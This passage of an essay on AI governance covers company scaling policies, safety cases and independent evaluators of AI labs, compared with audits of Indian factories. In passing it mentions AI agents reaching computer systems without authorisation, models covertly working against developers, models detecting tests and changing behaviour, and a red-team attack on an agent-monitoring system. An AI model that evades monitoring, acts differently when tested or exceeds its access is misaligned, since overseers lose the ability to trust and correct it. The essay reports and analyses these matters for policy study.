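*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives probably the most candid defence of compute thresholds, arguing that governments may have no other tenable measure until they have agencies able to evaluate the risks themselves. If that is right, officials use the thresholds because they lack the expertise to judge models and cannot simply take the developers' word. Porter's accountants defended their discretion before giving in to numerical rules, but the AI experts did not, and some of the researchers who understood the thresholds best recommended them.

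### Anthropic's promise to pause

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between compute thresholds, capability thresholds (what a model can do), and risk thresholds (how likely it is to cause harm). The reactor safety goals of 1986 were risk thresholds, but AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a few weeks before governments discussed such policies at a British summit on AI safety. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of the ability to act on its own. Anthropic promised to pause training if it did not have the safeguards for the next level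 ready in time.

The policy also committed Anthropic to repeating its tests whenever a model's "effective compute" had quadrupled, and at least every three months to allow for better ways of using the model. Effective compute adjusts for better training methods, so compute used with a method twice as efficient counts double. This adjustment answers one of Hooker's objections, but it means outsiders can no longer check the number by counting chips.

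In October 2024, Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a "more flexible and nuanced approach". Staff could now weigh several kinds of evidence about whether a model had reached a threshold, and the interval between evaluations grew from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late under the old rules. It said this had posed little risk, which is probably true, and such cases help explain why people find strict rules irritating. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates such policies, lowered Anthropic's score because the new version replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with more qualitative descriptions. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model to which it applied level 3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

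Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and what the company is doing about them.

### What the numbers decided

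A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Two of Anthropic's system cards show how it used its thresholds before version 3.0.

For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk, so the result was within the acceptable range. But each group had only eight to ten people, and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. At the extremes, the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Anthropic said that it could not rule out the danger and still applied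 its level 3 safeguards.

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, against a different threshold, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. One test measured how much faster the model could make a piece of software run. Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup, and the model's best result was 427-fold. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that the model performed too well on most of the automated tests for them to rule out this ability. It concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, partly because none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools.

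| Model | Measured result | Anthropic's reference figure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | People with the model scored 2.5 times as high | Acceptable up to 2.8 | Apply stricter safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Software ran 427 times faster | About 40 hours of expert work at 300 | Threshold not reached |

If Anthropic had followed the numbers strictly, it would probably have made the opposite decision in the first case and been at least more alarmed in the second. Discretion therefore made it more cautious about weapons and less cautious about automated research. Both decisions were reasonable, since the weapons trial was tiny and a junior researcher does much more than speed up code. However, an outsider can check a ratio of 2.5 against a limit of 2.8 but cannot check the judgment of 16 employees whose company wants to release the model.

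These cards also show that the policy had depended more on judgment than the promise to pause suggested. Anthropic would have had to pause only if its own staff concluded that a model had crossed a threshold and that its safeguards were inadequate.

### OpenAI's "Critical" model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, had four levels of risk from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and would keep developing it only if it scored high or below. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to two, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main dangers. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would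 still have to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

One of the new thresholds contained a number. A model would be Critical for self-improvement if, among other possibilities, it let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The thresholds for cyberattacks had no number. A model would be Critical if it could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems. A tester can count the flaws a model finds, but someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and how well defended they must be.

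In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, it named Astra its first model at that level. Two days after the designation, it began releasing the model, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The first framework allowed for safeguards, so OpenAI might have argued under it that a well-protected Astra no longer counted as critical. Readers in 2023 could still easily have taken "critical" to mean that OpenAI would stop. By 2026 the label meant that a model needed much stronger protection, so OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

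### Why the promises weakened

Both companies moved their policies from fixed rules towards discretion and gave similar reasons: competition and inconclusive tests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies might set the pace, and it would lose influence over how the technology developed. Anthropic had also expected models to clearly pass or clearly fail the tests, but models came to fall in a wide range between the two, where the evidence supported neither conclusion.

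The second reason is convincing, and the two system cards support it. The first is harder to assess. A careful company that stops may well do little good if nobody else does. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would mean losing ground to them. The new policy no longer requires a pause when Anthropic is level with its rivals or behind them, which is when a company has the most reason to neglect safety.

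Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of version 3.0, told *Time* that he understood the change but took it as a bad sign, because he thought it showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Anthropic answers that people will learn more from frequent public reports than they did from a yes-or-no threshold. That is plausible, provided somebody outside the company reads the reports closely and can act on them.

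Anthropic's weakening of its rule fits Porter's account better than the original promises do. Nobody with power over the company had forced it to accept the rule, and it said it hoped to persuade other companies and governments to adopt similar ones. When the rule became burdensome, no outsider could make the company keep it. The Army engineers could not have dropped the benefit-cost ratio in this way, because Congress and the Budget Bureau controlled their funding.

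California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and implement a safety framework, and provides civil penalties for violations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

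Whoever was right, an outsider was now using a company's own standard against it, as railroads and power companies had done to the Corps. Porter would expect OpenAI to respond by spelling out its rules in more detail. But unlike the Corps, an AI company writes the rule that the state then enforces, so it can also respond by promising less. Any company's lawyers would now prefer stating a goal to giving a guarantee. Anthropic dropped its pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, though it gave other reasons, and competition alone may explain the change.

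### Safety cases

A capability threshold is used to decide whether a model is dangerous. Once a company has said that it is, as OpenAI did with Astra, the remaining question is whether the safeguards are good enough. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Suppose a developer claims that criminals are very unlikely to succeed in using its model to attack a power grid. It might support this by claiming that a filter blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests and that staff catch nine in ten of those that get through. If the two safeguards fail independently, one harmful request in 1,000 succeeds. A good reviewer would ask whether a disguise that fools the filter would also fool the staff. If it always did, one in 100 would succeed. The result depends on both the numbers and the argument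 that connects them, and it takes some expertise to find the weak point in that argument.

Other industries adopted safety cases partly because fixed rules had failed. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that operators should have to show how they would control the hazards of their platforms, instead of mainly following detailed regulations. An operator can obey every regulation without thinking about what might go wrong on its platform, and the same could be true of an AI developer that runs every required test.

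But people can also write a safety case without thinking. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's recent safety case listed about 40 per cent of the hazards as "open" and another 30 per cent as "unclassified". Most of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

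## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI companies, 2023 to 2026

The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had endorsed the work without checking it properly, so bringing in an outsider did not help. AI companies now face the same problem with third-party evaluators, outside bodies that test a system or check its developer's claims. Several of these evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. The company usually chooses the evaluator and decides what it may see, and an experiment on Indian factories gives good reason to worry about this arrangement.

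### Who pays the auditor

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

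The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much as English ambulance services recorded suspiciously many arrivals at eight minutes. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring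 more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

An invented example shows how the incentives changed. Suppose an auditor earns $1,000 a year from a factory and expects to keep it as a client for five more years. If reporting a violation gives him an even chance of losing the client, reporting it costs him $2,500 on average. If someone else assigns the work at random, reporting it costs him nothing. And if the regulator rechecks one report in five and bars anyone it catches lying from $5,000 of future work, a false report costs him $1,000 on average.

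Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment doesn't show how well random assignment would work without the repeat measurements or the new pay. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

### Government testers without a veto

Britain and the United States both announced institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023. The British institute started with £100 million of public money and hired researchers from leading AI companies. It tests whether models can help with hacking or chemical and biological weapons, and how easily people can get around the models' safeguards. Because taxpayers fund it, it does not need AI companies as customers.

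But the institute has no legal right to see a model. Companies give it access voluntarily, often before release, and it cannot stop a release if the results are bad. When it published its first results, in May 2024, it used colours instead of names for the five models it had tested. That November it named a model, Anthropic's new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it published the results of a joint test with its American counterpart.

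The American institute is part of NIST, the agency that scored DARPA's speech tests. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, and that August the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact in government for such testing, but it cannot block a model either.

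An AI company can delay or narrow a tester's access, or refuse it next time, whereas factories in the Gujarat experiment could not turn away the auditors randomly assigned to them. Even a tester with a secure budget therefore has a reason to be tactful, similar to but milder than an auditor's fear of losing a client.

METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, is in a similar position. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, including for research and engineering. It has ample funding from other sources, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so governments partly depend on the same small group of experts as the companies do.

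### From approved reports to office space

Outside testers used to work under tight restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included extracts from testers' contracts, which required them to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also treated anything an unreleased model produced during the tests as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered to pay all its testers, some of whom declined, and never made payment depend on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, though a paid tester may still hope for another contract.

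Evaluators could sometimes disagree with a company in public. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

During 2026 several companies' AI agents reached real computer systems without authorisation. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. President Trump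 praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

The companies and evaluators then had to negotiate terms. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because of worries about trade secrets. Reuters later reported that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on (carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

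Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the result on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic could not veto their reports, but it could remove information in narrow categories. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it did not reveal what had been removed.

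Only METR had this top level of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without approval, while those at the lowest level need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the government, the bank can't send them away, and their superiors can order it to change what it does. Gyges had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong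 social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thought METR would probably have to withdraw under accountants' standards of independence.

Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, is closer to the factories' old auditors. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with an AI company should do this work. Anthropic itself says evaluators need financial independence. It has also acknowledged that there are no settled standards for funding or access, and it was discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

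### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence removed

METR soon published the results of a separate project, begun before Amodei's pledge, in which its researchers spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that much of the change came from the company's use of AI in its own research. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

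This came out on 5 November, weeks after Amodei had called for a slower pace and shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. The timing counts against the strongest version of Gyges's criticism, since a captured evaluator is unlikely to have chosen that moment. METR was not uniformly hostile. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

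The weakness was that readers could not check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. An outsider therefore knows that METR relied on judgment but cannot tell whether she would have judged the evidence differently. Lewis's group could criticise the reactor study's error bars because the whole study was public.

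ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but a company that cared only about its commercial secrets could make it too, and readers have no way to tell which motive is behind it.

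Ajeya Cotra, who worked on one of METR's incident investigations, had argued for the opposite policy that September. She wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) that it was too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because the companies' claims are too vague to confirm or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wanted evaluators to investigate as scientists do and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust METR's honesty, but not its judgment on hard questions. Publication would also make it easier to spot an evaluator that was too friendly to a company.

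Cotra's proposal could partly serve the purpose that repeat measurements served in Gujarat, since other experts could check an evaluator's conclusions against the evidence. They could do this only to the extent that the company releases the evidence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. They had different jobs and different terms.

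- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It could set its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research would send six people for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. This is set out in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
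- Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire would study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. He was pleased with the choice of evaluators overall but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's promise of employee-like access. Transluce likewise described its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

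Transluce also published its terms in unusual detail. It takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests were refused. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside OpenAI's management but still part of the OpenAI organisation.

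The restriction on internal models matters because a company's most advanced models are often unreleased. Readers of Transluce's report could learn that the tests work well on an older model without learning anything about the one OpenAI's staff are using.

Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Assessors contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance have to involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and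 that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks interviews are important because employees "tell you what you're missing".

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But in October it had dismissed three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, employees who have seen colleagues dismissed after communicating with evaluators will probably say less to the next one.

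Critics of these schemes fear the kind of audit Power described, which examines procedures instead of the work itself. Transluce's pilot partly fits that description because it mainly examines OpenAI's own tests, although Transluce can also run some of its own. Trying to break a system is a better safeguard against empty reassurance, because it can expose problems that a review of paperwork would miss. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses.

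### Whom the public would trust

Opinion polls suggest that people want outsiders to check AI systems. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In a Gallup survey the same year, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, while fewer wanted the government or the companies to do it.

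These polls predate the incidents of 2026, so distrust of the companies may have grown since. They also asked about independent experts in general, so a respondent may have imagined a public laboratory and might feel differently about a non-profit that depends for access on the company it is testing. No one has shown that METR's or Apollo's reports make people trust AI companies more, and the Dutch and Korean experiment on government transparency gives little reason to expect that they do.

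The embedded evaluators cannot stop the use of an AI product. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also published in 2025, 88 per cent of people thought it important for the government or regulators to have that power when a product posed a risk of serious harm.

### American states and the choice of auditor

American states have come closest to requiring outside audits. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such requirement. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

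An annual audit would be a large improvement on the pilots because it would not depend on a chief executive's promise. But if each developer hires its own auditor, the audits will resemble Gujarat's before the experiment, or New York City's bias audits of hiring software.

Two other California bills were about the auditors themselves. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. That would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the easiest certifier if they could choose. AB 1405, introduced in the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct to it. A public register would make it harder for a bad auditor to start again under another name, but it would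 not change who hires auditors.

A state that sues an AI company can ask a judge to make the company hand over documents and make its staff testify, whereas METR and Apollo have to negotiate for both. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Europe's powers and its missing standards

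The European Commission does have the power that the British respondents wanted. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model's source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

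This is the nearest AI equivalent of Gujarat's reform, because the Commission can choose and pay the experts. Day-to-day checking is less independent. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. The code asks developers of the most powerful models to have outside evaluators test those models, but the developer picks the evaluator. A developer can also skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and found no one qualified.

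For "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants, the Act relies on technical standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these through a joint committee of experts sent by their members, the national standards bodies. A company that follows the finished standards is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law, so the drafters strongly influence what the law requires in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. Companies know how the systems work, but they can also afford years of meetings more easily than a patients' group or a trade union can.

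The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed the date. The committee had hoped to reuse international standards, but those mostly help an organisation manage risks to its own goals, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. A right such as non-discrimination is hard to turn into a test an engineer can apply, as the COMPAS dispute showed. The drafters also have to reach broad agreement, and national bodies then comment and vote on each draft. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to shorten the procedure, partly by letting some drafts skip the final vote. European lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

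Evaluators have been quicker to write standards for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions an evaluator should work under. Transluce will use it to describe its work at OpenAI. Readers can use the standard to judge how freely an evaluator could work, but it does not define how safe a model should be.

### Where the comparison with factories fails

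The table sets the main schemes beside the reformed system in Gujarat.

| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | A random draw | A central pool | The state regulator |
| British and American institutes | The government, if the company grants access | Taxpayers | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic |
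| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | OpenAI |
| European Commission's own tests | The Commission | European taxpayers | The Commission |

METR and Transluce have already dealt with much of the payment problem by refusing fees. Money from a central pool would not fix the remaining problems of selection and access. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying that the problem "as always, is money". He is probably right about the industry as a whole, since donations may not support enough evaluators for every company.

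Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could all measure soot, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and their evaluators specialise. A random draw might assign a group that studies biological weapons to test a model's hacking ability. With only four evaluators in the draw, each would expect to be assigned the same company about once every four years, and so would still have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

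The Gujarat auditors had a legal limit for particulates and a standard way to measure them, so a second visit could reveal a false reading. Evaluators of AI have no agreed limit for deception, and two honest teams might reach different conclusions from the same transcripts. A model may also detect a test and change its own behavior, whereas a chimney's emissions would change for an audit only if someone intervened, such as a manager burning cleaner fuel that day. Measuring a chimney doesn't usually require trade secrets, but METR's most useful evidence about Anthropic was the material Anthropic least wanted its competitors to read.

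The most common failure is probably different too. Gujarat's auditors under the old system reported false numbers, whereas an AI company that wants a reassuring report can more easily narrow the questions or withhold its newest model. Nobody has shown that METR, Apollo or Transluce has reported false numbers, and all three have been frank about their limits.

Regulators could still adopt the practice of repeating measurements. A second team that the company had not chosen could examine the same unredacted evidence as METR and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions. This would reveal no trade secrets and would show how much the result depended on who judged the evidence.
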